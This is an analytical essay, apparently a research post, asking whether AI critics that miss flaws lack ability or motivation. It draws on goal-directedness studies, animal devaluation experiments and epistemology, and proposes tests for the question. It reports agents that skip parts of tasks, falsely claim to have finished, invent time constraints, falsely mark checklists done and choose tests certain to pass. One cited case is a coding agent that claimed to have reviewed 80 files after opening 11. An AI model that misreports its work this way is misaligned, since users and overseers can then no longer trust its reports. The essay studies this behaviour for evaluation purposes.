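Psychologists suggest that a motive can be distinguished from a habit by how behaviour responds when the value of its result changes. Goal-directed behaviour changes in response, whereas habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to that value. Someone in the habit of locking the front door, for example, may lock it even on the day the house is due to be demolished. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarises this research and applies a related idea to AI.

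### Two senses of motivation

In a thin sense, a critic is motivated to find flaws if it searches harder when finding them matters more, changes methods when it needs to, and keeps searching despite the drawbacks. For example, it checks a proof more thoroughly when more depends on the proof. If it can't run a program, it traces the code step by step. It keeps looking even when this uses up its budget, delays the end of the task or exposes its own mistake. Motivation in this sense comes in degrees, and a critic that only ever reruns the same tests has little of it, however often it reruns them.

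In a rich sense, a critic is motivated only if it cares about finding flaws, or has preferences of its own that finding them would satisfy. A chess program gives up a piece for a stronger attack and switches plans when its opponent blocks the first one. It therefore comes close to having a motive to win in the thin sense, but few people think it cares about winning.

The argument that critics fail to search because they are poorly motivated needs only the thin sense of "motivation". Most readers take words such as "lazy" and "reluctant" in the rich sense, and a record of which flaws a critic missed can't show that the rich sense applies.

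### The argument

Someone who suspects that a critic isn't really trying might reason as follows:

1. The critic recognises the flaw when someone shows it.
2. It can perform every step of a search that would find the flaw.
3. A user asked it to find flaws, and it did not find this one.
4. So the shortfall is not one of ability.
5. So the shortfall is one of motivation.

We often reason like this about people. If a student can solve every problem on a worksheet when the teacher sits beside him, but hands in half of it blank, the teacher will probably conclude that he didn't try.

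Everitt and colleagues tested something similar in eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated world. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error, so a good estimate required several. The researchers also tested how accurately each model estimated heights when that was its only task. From this they calculated how tall a tower it would build, on average, if it used the same ability in the larger task. Their score is

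goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (possible − random)

where *actual* is the model's average result, *random* is the result of choosing actions at random, and *possible* is the result of using its abilities fully.

The formula also works for critics. The imaginary critic of the 40-step proof found 37.5% of the flaws by checking 25 steps, and would have found 60% by checking all 40. If making objections at random would find almost nothing, the critic's score is 0.375/0.6, or about 0.63.

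Most models did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when height estimation was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went on without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

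These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulation's responses. The score also can't show why an ability went unused. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available capabilities towards a goal, so rigid habits and indifference would both lower it. They note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring carefully. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some shortfalls are not due to a lack of ability, but it doesn't support the further claim that they are due to a lack of motivation.

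### Where the claim about ability can fail

A critic that recognises a flaw may still have been unable to notice it, because the claim supplied a hypothesis that the critic would not have thought of alone.

A defender of the argument can reply that many useful hypotheses are general enough for the critic to think of them unaided. The definitions that helped Park and colleagues' judging model find missing steps were this general, and a model that can write a checklist of common errors could presumably have given itself similar help. This reply is good for familiar kinds of flaw but much weaker for the OpenBSD bug, where the critic had to combine three facts that no ordinary checklist would bring together.

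A critic may also be able to do each part of a search without being able to organise the whole. To search a long proof, it has to keep track of what it has checked, remember a definition from step 3 when it matters in step 31, and choose which pairs of steps to compare. Nguyen and colleagues' passage-by-passage harness did some of this work, so part of the gain in recall may have come from better organisation.

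But models sometimes state the right plan and then do not carry it out. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the larger tasks, although the researchers had to nudge them to consider that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro only needed to repeat an action it had just performed. The researchers also found that longer text did not explain the drop in performance. Poor organisation therefore probably does not explain that case, though a long proof requires far more organisation than a handful of blocks.

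A user who asks for a review of a proof doesn't always want every flaw listed, and a referee who reports one fatal error has usually done the job. But misunderstanding the request can't explain every shortfall, since Nguyen and colleagues' models missed many errors even though the prompt asked for every issue.

The word "can" also covers different degrees of ability. A basketball player who makes 40% of her three-point shots can make them, but a miss doesn't show that she wasn't trying. Similarly, a critic that finds a certain flaw in one run out of ten can find it, but the other nine runs don't show a lack of effort. Even constant failure is ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. Everitt and colleagues partly address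 this by comparing a model's average results with those predicted from its measured abilities.

### From unused ability to motivation

Even if the critic had the ability, it doesn't follow that it lacked motivation, because training may have taught it a habit of stopping early. Tsui's models corrected many more of their own errors when he added the word "Wait", and it seems unlikely that the word worked by increasing their motivation to be right.

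The best reply is that a thin motive is a learned policy that adjusts to how valuable the goal is, what means are available and how much effort they take. A critic whose policy doesn't adjust therefore lacks motivation by definition. This is true, but it explains almost nothing about the failure to search, just as a pocket calculator's lack of motivation doesn't explain why it rounds a number badly.

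Two critics might both stop after 12 steps of a 40-step proof. One always stops once it has written about 500 words, whatever is at stake. The other has learned to weigh the value of finding flaws against the value of finishing early, and it usually favours finishing early. If finding flaws became much more valuable, only the second critic would read on. Both lack a strong motive to find flaws, but competing motives explain only the second critic's stopping point.

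So the argument must also assume that the critic adjusts its behaviour to what is at stake and gives finding flaws too low a priority. Recall figures can't establish this. The researcher would have to vary the value of finding a flaw and see whether the search changes.

The argument is weaker for the rich sense of motivation, because none of its premises mentions caring or preferences. A critic could recognise every flaw, be able to perform and organise every check, and still stop early without wanting anything.

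### Agents that stop early and claim to have finished

The most detailed account of models that seem not to try is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It describes his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and gives few measurements. He often sets agents long tasks that are hard to check, and warns that this makes the problems more common and more visible than in ordinary use. Both models now have successors, and he thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

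On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then reported that it had finished. When Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a research paper and run some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It was most likely to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice. If he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not.

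He saw the same pattern in how agents handled flaws. One agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but included the answer to an intermediate step in the question itself. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. It pointed out the mistake immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

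The agent may have noticed the flaw only when it was asked about issues, because the question gave it a reason to start checking. Similarly, an agent that admits its work is incomplete may have compared the work with the instructions only after the user asked. Greenblatt thinks the agent might already have known "at some level" but is unsure. The example does show that the agent could find this flaw without a location or a specific hypothesis, which is better evidence of unused ability than recognition would be. It's weaker as a case of failed search, because the first request was to show the data, not to criticise it.

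Greenblatt also reports that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one. Once, the model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none.

The agents he used as reviewers described fairly simple work reasonably well, but they were much more likely to miss cheating unless he told them to look for it and what type to look for. He attributes this to a mixture of gullible reviewers and misleading reports from the agents that did the work. A reviewer can therefore fail because it believed a false account of the work, rather than because it didn't bother to search.

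The best evidence for a thin motive comes from his attempts to stop agents from finishing early. He told Opus 4.5 to be thorough, and it often ignored him. He gave it a checklist to complete before finishing, and it did only part of it. When a reviewing agent told it that something was missing, it said that the rest was future work or blamed time constraints that didn't exist. He then had a program block it from finishing until it declared the checklist complete, and it sometimes did so falsely. Finding a new way to finish early whenever someone blocks the old one looks like motivated behaviour, but the motive would be to finish, not to find flaws.

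The behaviour could also be a collection of separate habits. Phrases such as "left for future work" are common in technical writing, and each could have earned a reward in training without any overall aim of finishing. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.6 a very thorough checklist, it spent too long on unproductive checks, and without one it skipped parts of the task. A general aim of finishing early wouldn't explain the unproductive checks, which look more like poor judgement about which checks are worth making.

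### How Greenblatt explains the behaviour

Greenblatt calls the tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, which means trying to appear to have done well, in ways that may undermine other aims. He thinks the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If graders don't notice a missing part but do notice a failed attempt at it, training will reward the model for leaving that part out. A penalty for length, or a risk of running out of space, would further reward stopping early.

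He doesn't think the models have a coherent goal of deceiving anyone. He attributes most of the behaviour to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, and compares them to subconscious drives and rules of thumb. His explanation therefore requires motivation in the thin sense at most. To the extent that the behaviour consists of fixed rules of thumb, it requires no motivation at all and is hard to distinguish from a learned search policy.

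The same incentives might discourage a model from looking for flaws in its own work. Greenblatt reports, with less confidence, that agents avoided testing whether a whole program worked, even when he explicitly asked them to, and preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. He guesses that failed tests had led to low rewards in training, but he also suspects that the models were bad at this kind of testing. He says it's unclear, for many of his examples, how much of the behavior comes from motivation and how much from capability.

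A reader of his post distinguished two problems. An AI may try less hard to do a task well than to appear successful, or it may try hard and make innocent mistakes because the task is beyond it. The reader argued that the second problem may be more dangerous. People can see a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, where they can check the work, but a lack of ability may show only on tasks so hard that neither people nor the AI can tell a good answer from a bad one.

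Preventing critics from stopping early could therefore make their remaining failures harder to notice. Suppose a critic checks all 40 steps of a proof, describes each check accurately and reports no flaws. A reader would have good reason to trust it more than a critic that stopped at step 12. But if the proof omits a case that the critic could never have thought of, the verdict is still wrong, and the extra checking only makes it more convincing.

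### What "lazy" describes

The complaint reached the business press in July 2026, when the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) repeated a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to examine 80 files for problems. It said it had finished all 80 and provided a full report, but it had opened only 11.

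The story is second-hand and covers one case. Still, opening a file is so simple that the agent could presumably have opened the twelfth, so it probably didn't stop because it was unable to open more. It may have been unable to keep track of so many files, or it may have tended to write a summary after a certain amount of work. The false report was a separate failure, and a worse one for the user, who could otherwise have asked for the other 69 files.

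Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. In April 2026, Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become "lazy" because it cut its reasoning short and chose the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If that explanation is right, "lazy" was a fair description of the results but misleading about their cause, because a change meant to shorten the model's answers had also reduced the work behind them.

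Two people Nolan interviewed also pointed to incentives. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, said that human graders had favoured long answers, which looked more thorough but cost more to produce. Developers then rewarded brevity, and if they went too far, models did less than users had asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that developers train models to solve problems without using much computing power, and that such implicit goals can conflict with the user's instructions. Bengio's word "goals" fits the thin sense if a model weighs its use of computing power against the task, but not if it has only learned a habit of writing less.

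### Is it an error not to look?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who fails to look for evidence has reasoned badly or has gone wrong in some other way. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman (2020) calls rules for conducting an inquiry *zetetic* norms. The norm she discusses most is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to doing so.

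Her example is an hour spent outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To count correctly, she has to ignore most of what she could learn from the street around her. Yet under the usual rules for belief, people may always believe what their evidence supports, including irrelevant facts about passers-by. She concludes that philosophers should give up this permission, because the rules of inquiry are as much a part of good thinking as the rules for belief.

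If the question is which flaws a proof contains, a full answer normally requires checking every step. A critic that stops at step 12 of 40 therefore falls short of Friedman's norm, even if every flaw it reports is real. So does one that uses up its budget on spelling mistakes. But the norm applies only to someone who wants the answer. If a critic wants nothing, the norm applies to the user, and the critic is more like a faulty instrument. A thin motive might be enough for the norm to apply to the critic, but Friedman writes about people and doesn't consider the question.

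Friedman considers a looser version of the norm, which requires people either to take the means to an answer or to stop wanting it. A critic could satisfy this version by giving up the aim of finding every flaw after step 12, which is what users complain about. She replies that people with excellent reason to inquire plausibly ought to take the means anyway. A user's request for a complete list could be such a reason.

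*Evidentialists* distinguish more sharply between believing something and looking for evidence about it. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time, however they came to have it. Hilary Kornblith gives the example of a young physicist so absorbed in his success that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection to his theory, and considers the physicist's belief in the theory unjustified. Feldman and Conee answer that if the physicist is unaware that anyone has objected, his evidence hasn't changed, so his belief is as justified as before, though he may have the character flaw of lacking intellectual integrity.

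On this view, a critic that finds no mistake in 12 steps may be justified in believing that those steps are sound, even if it chose to stop there. It isn't justified in believing that the whole proof is sound, because its evidence includes not having checked the other 28 steps. Evidentialism can therefore explain what is wrong with reporting 80 finished files after opening 11, but not what is wrong with opening so few.

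The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford thought that people also have a duty to gather evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* recounts his story of a shipowner who believes on insufficient evidence that his ship is safe. Clifford judges him equally guilty whether or not the ship sinks. By the same standard, a reviewer who checks a proof carelessly is equally at fault even if the proof is sound.

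Some philosophers defend evidentialism by limiting what it covers. In *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, McGrath argues that people are not always obliged to form a belief that would be justified, so Friedman could ignore the passers-by without doing anything wrong. Evidentialism can then remain an account of justification, while other norms govern inquiry.

### Diligence without preferences

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical rather than distinctively epistemic. This would make diligence mainly a matter of will. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single measurements fit that view, because the model had written what it should do and then did something else.

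A diligent critic has to make checks even when they are tedious or demanding, but it also has to know which checks are worth making. The radiologists who skipped most of the lung tissue in a scan were not careless, because they knew where nodules tend to be. Opus 4.6 put plenty of work into its long checklist, but much of that work went into checks that achieved little.

Virtue theorists treat such qualities as traits of character. Friedman mentions a strand of this work that studies actions such as considering objections and searching for evidence. On this approach, the physicist's character, which Feldman and Conee set aside, becomes the main subject. A critic would not count as thorough after one complete review, because that might result from luck or from a harness that forced it to continue. It would have to be thorough across many kinds of artifact, including when nobody was likely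 to check.

A critic could have that trait without preferences of its own. Many people work carefully on things that don't interest them, so diligence doesn't require caring about the particular task. They usually do care about something else, such as their pay or reputation, and this keeps them checking when it would be easier to stop. But training could in principle produce the same persistence in a system that cares about nothing, so thoroughness requires motivation in at most the thin sense.

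Diligence might require more if it means resisting a temptation to stop. A critic with no preference for easy work has no such temptation, so it could be thorough without deserving credit. Feldman and Conee make a similar distinction about belief. They hold that people deserve praise or blame only for beliefs they control, but that a belief can be unjustified whether or not they control it. A review can likewise be incomplete even if the critic is not the kind of thing that can be blamed.

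## Tests that could separate motivation from learned policy

Animal psychologists use a standard experiment, the *outcome-devaluation* test, to tell habits from goal-directed actions. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food less valuable to it, and see whether it still presses. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed much of the theory behind the test. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that a goal-directed animal acts with the goal in memory, while a habitual one presses more automatically. Actions can become habits with practice.

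*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a typical version, in which mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutrition drink. Before one test they could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, so they had little reason to want more. Before another they drank a different flavour, to control for being full. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned by pressing than after drinking the other one.

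The lever delivers no food during the test, because an animal acting from habit could otherwise learn from the unwanted food to stop pressing. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* used a drug that causes nausea to put animals off their food. The animals went to the food tray less often but kept pressing the lever. The control animals pressed less only when the lever delivered the food again. Their pressing was habitual even though their visits to the tray depended on the food's value, so an animal can be goal-directed in one behaviour and not in another.

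An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the reward has lost its value doesn't always have a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluing the reward made no difference to how much rats pressed after two or eight training sessions, reduced pressing after 16, and again made no difference after 31. Two sessions are hardly enough to form a habit. Similarly, a critic that doesn't respond to a change in value may have failed to work out what the change means for its search.

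### Devaluing flaws

A researcher could adapt the test by giving a critic a paper with two sections that contain the same number of flaws, and mentioning that the authors have decided to cut one of the sections. Without retraining the critic or giving it feedback, the researcher would then count its checks in each section. Swapping which section is cut would control for differences between the sections.

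*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gave rats a similar choice between two levers. Each lever had earned a different food, and after the researchers devalued one food, the rats pressed its lever less than the other. Because the rats had two options, a general drop in activity can't explain the result.

A researcher could also run the test in the other direction, by telling the critic that a wrong drug dose in the paper would harm patients, while other errors would only need a printed correction. If the critic's search depends on the value of what it finds, the critic should then spend more of its checks on the doses.

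A rat has to work out that pressing the lever is pointless by combining what it knows about the lever with the food's new value. Unlike the rat, a critic that reads "flaws in section 4 don't matter" can treat the sentence as an instruction to skip section 4, without working anything out. A better test would give the critic a fact from which it has to draw the conclusion itself, such as an editor's letter saying that section 4 won't be published.

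There seems to be no published devaluation test of a language-model critic. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a related experiment, in which a model moves through a maze with two kinds of tile, Gold and Mold. Researchers would steer its activations in a rewarding direction on Gold and a punishing one on Mold, then swap the two and see whether the model starts to seek Mold. This is a weaker test of goals than devaluation, because new rewards can change a habit too.

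### What each account predicts

In the table below, a critic with a *weak motive* adjusts its search to the value of finding flaws but gives that value a low priority. This is motivation in the thin sense. A critic with a *fixed policy* doesn't adjust its search, and a critic that lacks ability already searches as well as it can. The last column shows where two of these accounts predict the same result.

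| Test | Lack of ability | Fixed policy | Weak motive | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make flaws in one section worthless | Checks may move, but the critic finds no more elsewhere | Checks stay where they were | Checks move to the other section, and the critic finds more there | None |
| Raise the stakes, with the same token limit | No change in recall | No change in recall | Recall rises | Ability and policy |
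| Make each check more expensive | Same checks, while the critic can afford them | Same checks, while the critic can afford them | Fewer checks, unless the stakes rise too | Ability and policy |
| Block the usual method | Fails, even when told which other method to use | Fails, but succeeds when told | Switches method if enough is at stake | Ability and policy, until someone names the method |
| Train on a few thorough reviews in one field, test in another | Little change | Recall rises | Recall may rise | Policy and motive |
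| Put the same flaws in the critic's own work and in someone else's | Misses the same flaws in both | May miss more in its own | May miss more in its own | Policy and motive |
| Ask afterwards whether the search was complete | Reports no gaps, or gaps it can't fill | Reports gaps it can fill | Reports gaps it can fill, or hides them | Policy and motive |

Changing the stakes or the effort required can reveal a weak motive, but it can't show whether a critic lacks ability or follows a fixed policy. Training examples and follow-up questions can rule out a lack of ability, which still leaves policy and motive as possible explanations. A researcher therefore needs at least one test of each kind. A real critic may also have all three problems at once.

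### Weighing value against cost

Varying both the value of finding a flaw and the time a check takes gives sharper predictions than varying either alone. In the 40-step proof, ten steps each have a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, ten have an 8% chance and 20 have a 2% chance. If finding a flaw saves *v* minutes and a check takes *c* minutes, a step is worth checking when its chance of a flaw is above *c*/*v*. The table shows how many steps each of four imaginary critics would check.

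| Value of a flaw | Cost of a check | Counts the full value | Counts a third of the value | Fixed habit | Checks more if stakes sound high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 minute | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the first row, the critic with a weak motive (the one that counts a third of the value), the one with a fixed habit, and the one that responds only to how serious the task sounds all check ten steps. When value and cost both triple, the critic with a weak motive checks ten steps again, but the one that responds to seriousness checks 20. A critic that could keep track of only ten steps would be hard to distinguish from the one with the fixed habit.

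*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies the same reasoning to thinking time. People and models might expect the same gain in accuracy from thinking longer but value it differently. A model may also keep writing because its training favoured features of long answers, whether or not they made the answers more accurate. The paper proposes giving models randomly chosen reasoning budgets to measure how much extra computation helps. A test of critics would need the same measurement, since a critic that doesn't search longer when the stakes rise may have nothing to gain from doing so.

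### Stated stakes and incentives

Several recent studies have tested whether models work harder when a prompt offers them something. The most careful of them, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from a certain country or saving 60 giant pandas. The choices were consistent enough that rankings fitted to them predicted about 94% of further choices.

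The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task, such as essays and translations. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Model judges that weren't told which outcome each piece was written for chose the one for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

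When the prompt stressed how important the competition was and urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. This shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect better work, which makes the first result much more informative.

This result is good evidence that these models' stated preferences did not work as incentives, but it is weaker evidence about a motive to find flaws, because the prize had nothing to do with the quality of the essay for its reader. By contrast, if a user says that a missed flaw could crash an aircraft, the stakes come from the flaw itself.

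Harmful consequences did affect the models' work. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the judges preferred a model's work to what it had written with no cause at stake only 40.5% of the time. This looks like holding back on purpose, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the weaker work may reflect a learned form of partial refusal.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found that offering models money for correct answers made no significant difference. The study ran each of 23 models 20 times on each of eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Addition left no room for improvement because every answer was already right, but accuracy averaged only 27.2% on counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits, a task that resembles an exhaustive search. Every condition had the same limit of 2,048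 tokens including reasoning, as a test of stakes requires, but that may have been too few for a more careful count.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that incentives stated in a prompt had no effect in the four tasks where it tested them. It distinguishes these from incentives built into the task, such as a penalty that reduces the score. A test of critics could build in an incentive by deducting each check from a budget that the critic can see, instead of only describing checks as expensive.

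Other results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put ten motivational messages in front of tasks for five older models, including GPT-4o. Encouraging messages had mixed effects, but calling a task meaningless or futile reliably shortened the answers and lowered a judging model's ratings of their effort. However, the message about futility included the words "no point in trying hard", so the models may just have been following instructions.

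*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) has the same problem. It told GPT-OSS-20B that the model would earn praise either for caution or for confident, concise answers. At the high reasoning setting, the model solved 19 of 24 mathematics problems with the caution prompt and 16 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the medium setting, it solved 15 with each. Its hidden reasoning was longer with the caution prompt, but that may be because the other prompt asked for concise answers.

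Stakes can still change what models decide. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 21 models to assign projects either to an AI system or to a person who might enjoy the work. All 21 gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment as the stakes rose. None of these studies asked a model to search for flaws, so they don't show whether higher stakes would make a critic more thorough.

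### More tokens and better search

Collins and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens for the ten models for which the number was available. Nine of them used fewer tokens when the stakes were high, probably because accuracy then clearly outweighed enjoyment and the choice was easier. All ten used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers. The number of tokens may therefore reflect how difficult a decision is for the model rather than how hard it tries.

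Reasoning-effort settings are also an unreliable way to vary effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the setting made almost no difference to how much two models wrote about arithmetic problems. Length varied far more between tasks than between settings. The paper's explanation is that the setting mostly limits length, while training determines how a model uses tokens within the limit.

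A higher setting can affect agents differently on different tasks. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents on one benchmark took about as many turns as before but wrote more in each, while on a programming benchmark they also took more turns. The extra turns may or may not have been useful. Similarly, a critic that uses twice as many tokens might check twice as many steps or reread the same ones.

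A test of critics should record which parts the critic checked and how many real flaws it found. It should also include artifacts without flaws, because high stakes might only make the critic more likely to object. In ErrorBench, telling models how many errors a passage contained changed the number they reported far more than it improved their corrections.

### Internal signals for persistence and stopping

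Some models seem to set the approximate length of their reasoning before they begin it. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a direction in a model's activations controls the length of its reasoning, and that this signal is already present once the model has processed the question.

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studied a decision closer to choosing where to look next. A model searching for related items stays within one cluster for a while and then switches to another. Activity along one direction in the model's activations rose before a switch, and adding that direction made models switch more often. The effect's strength varied with the model and the layer, and subtracting the direction had a less consistent effect.

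Phan and colleagues improved error-finding with a direction that concerns detection more than persistence. Adding this direction raised the share of faulty steps found on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, by about 5%. In a few cases it also made models reject more correct solutions.

Steering can show that an internal signal affects when a model stops or switches, but it can't show whether the signal reflects a habit or a motive, because either would have some internal cause. Telling them apart would require varying the stakes and checking whether the signal changes. A signal that depended on the question but not on the stakes would suggest a fixed policy. If the signal instead rose with the value of finding a flaw and fell with the effort of looking, and holding it constant removed the effect of the stakes on stopping and switching, the critic would have something that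 works like a minimal motive.

### Restoring an unused ability

Tsui's work on self-correction provides evidence on two of the proposed tests, training on examples from other fields and comparing a model's own work with someone else's. He tested a small Llama model that he had trained on 5,306 mostly non-mathematical examples, and another that DeepSeek built from the same base model with about 600,000 reasoning examples. The table averages his figures over three sets of problems.

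| Training | Blind spot | Accuracy with the error in a user's message | Accuracy with the error in the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,306 examples | 22% | 51% | 40% |
| About 600,000 examples | 21% | 70% | 52% |

Before the extra training, the ordinary Llama model had an average blind spot of 90%. The small set of examples therefore reduced the blind spot about as much as a set over a hundred times larger. The larger set led to much better accuracy on errors in users' messages, which suggests that it also improved the model's ability to correct them. These results fit the idea that a modest number of examples can change a habit, but a missing ability takes more training.

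The result of training on 5,306 examples doesn't show how few would be enough, since that is still a fair number. It also doesn't separate learned policy from motivation, because the examples might have taught the model a routine for checking or made it give higher priority to being right. Repeating the tests of stakes and cost after the training could help distinguish the two.

Tsui's comparison between a model's own errors and a user's has a similar limit. The user's error is in a message that ends before the model's turn begins, while the model's own error comes in the middle of its turn. Tsui notes that his design can't vary the source of an error separately from its position. A model might therefore fail to correct itself because it rarely revises an answer partway through, rather than because the answer is its own.

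Tsui found a difference in activations between the two conditions. Subtracting this difference from the activations of two small models made them correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations in the direction of this difference, so "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism.

A researcher could show the critic the same finished proof in two new sessions, labelled as its own work in one and as a stranger's in the other. The user supplies the proof both times, so its position in the conversation is the same, and a habit of not reopening answers would not make the results differ. A motive to protect its own work should make the critic report fewer flaws when the proof is labelled as its own. But training might also have taught it to be polite about some people's work or modest about its own, so the test should vary both the label and what the critic has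 to lose by finding a flaw.

### Blocked methods and questions afterwards

A researcher could block a critic's usual method by taking away its ability to run programs and leaving it only the source code, after confirming that it can trace the code by hand when told to. If the critic then keeps trying to run the program or gives up, it has an ability that its policy doesn't use. If it traces the code only when a missed bug would have serious consequences, that suggests a weak motive. Greenblatt's agents found new ways to end the task when he blocked the old ones, but he didn't block a method of searching.

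His agents also typically admitted that their work was incomplete as soon as he asked. A controlled version would ask the critic whether its search was complete, compare its answer with a record of the files it opened, and then ask it to fill the gaps. If it finds the missing flaws, it had the ability to find them. The first question may work as a hint that something is missing, so the researcher should also ask it after complete searches.

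The researcher could also vary what happens after a critic admits a gap in its search. In one condition the critic has to continue the search itself, and in the other a second critic takes over. A critic with a motive to finish should report fewer gaps when it would have to do the extra work, while one that merely has a habit of summarising too early should report them equally often in both conditions.

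### Policies trained to respond to stakes

A pass would be the hardest result to interpret. Suppose developers trained a critic on prompts marked "low stakes" or "high stakes", and rewarded longer searches only for the high-stakes prompts. The critic would respond to stakes as a motivated critic should, but it might only have learned to search longer when it sees the "high stakes" label. Such training is realistic, since developers already train models to vary how long they think. For example, *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), cited in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), used reinforcement learning to control the length of a model's reasoning.

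Unfamiliar situations make this kind of imitation harder. The editor's letter, for example, changes the value of flaws without mentioning stakes, and tripling value and cost together exposes a critic that responds only to important-sounding words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides another control. It rearranges an agent's surroundings without changing the task's difficulty and tests whether the agent behaves the same way. Similarly, a critic should search equally hard when a prompt describes the same stakes in different words.

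A critic that passed all these tests in situations unlike its training would be motivated in the thin sense, no matter how it had learned to search. The tests couldn't show whether it was also motivated in the rich sense.
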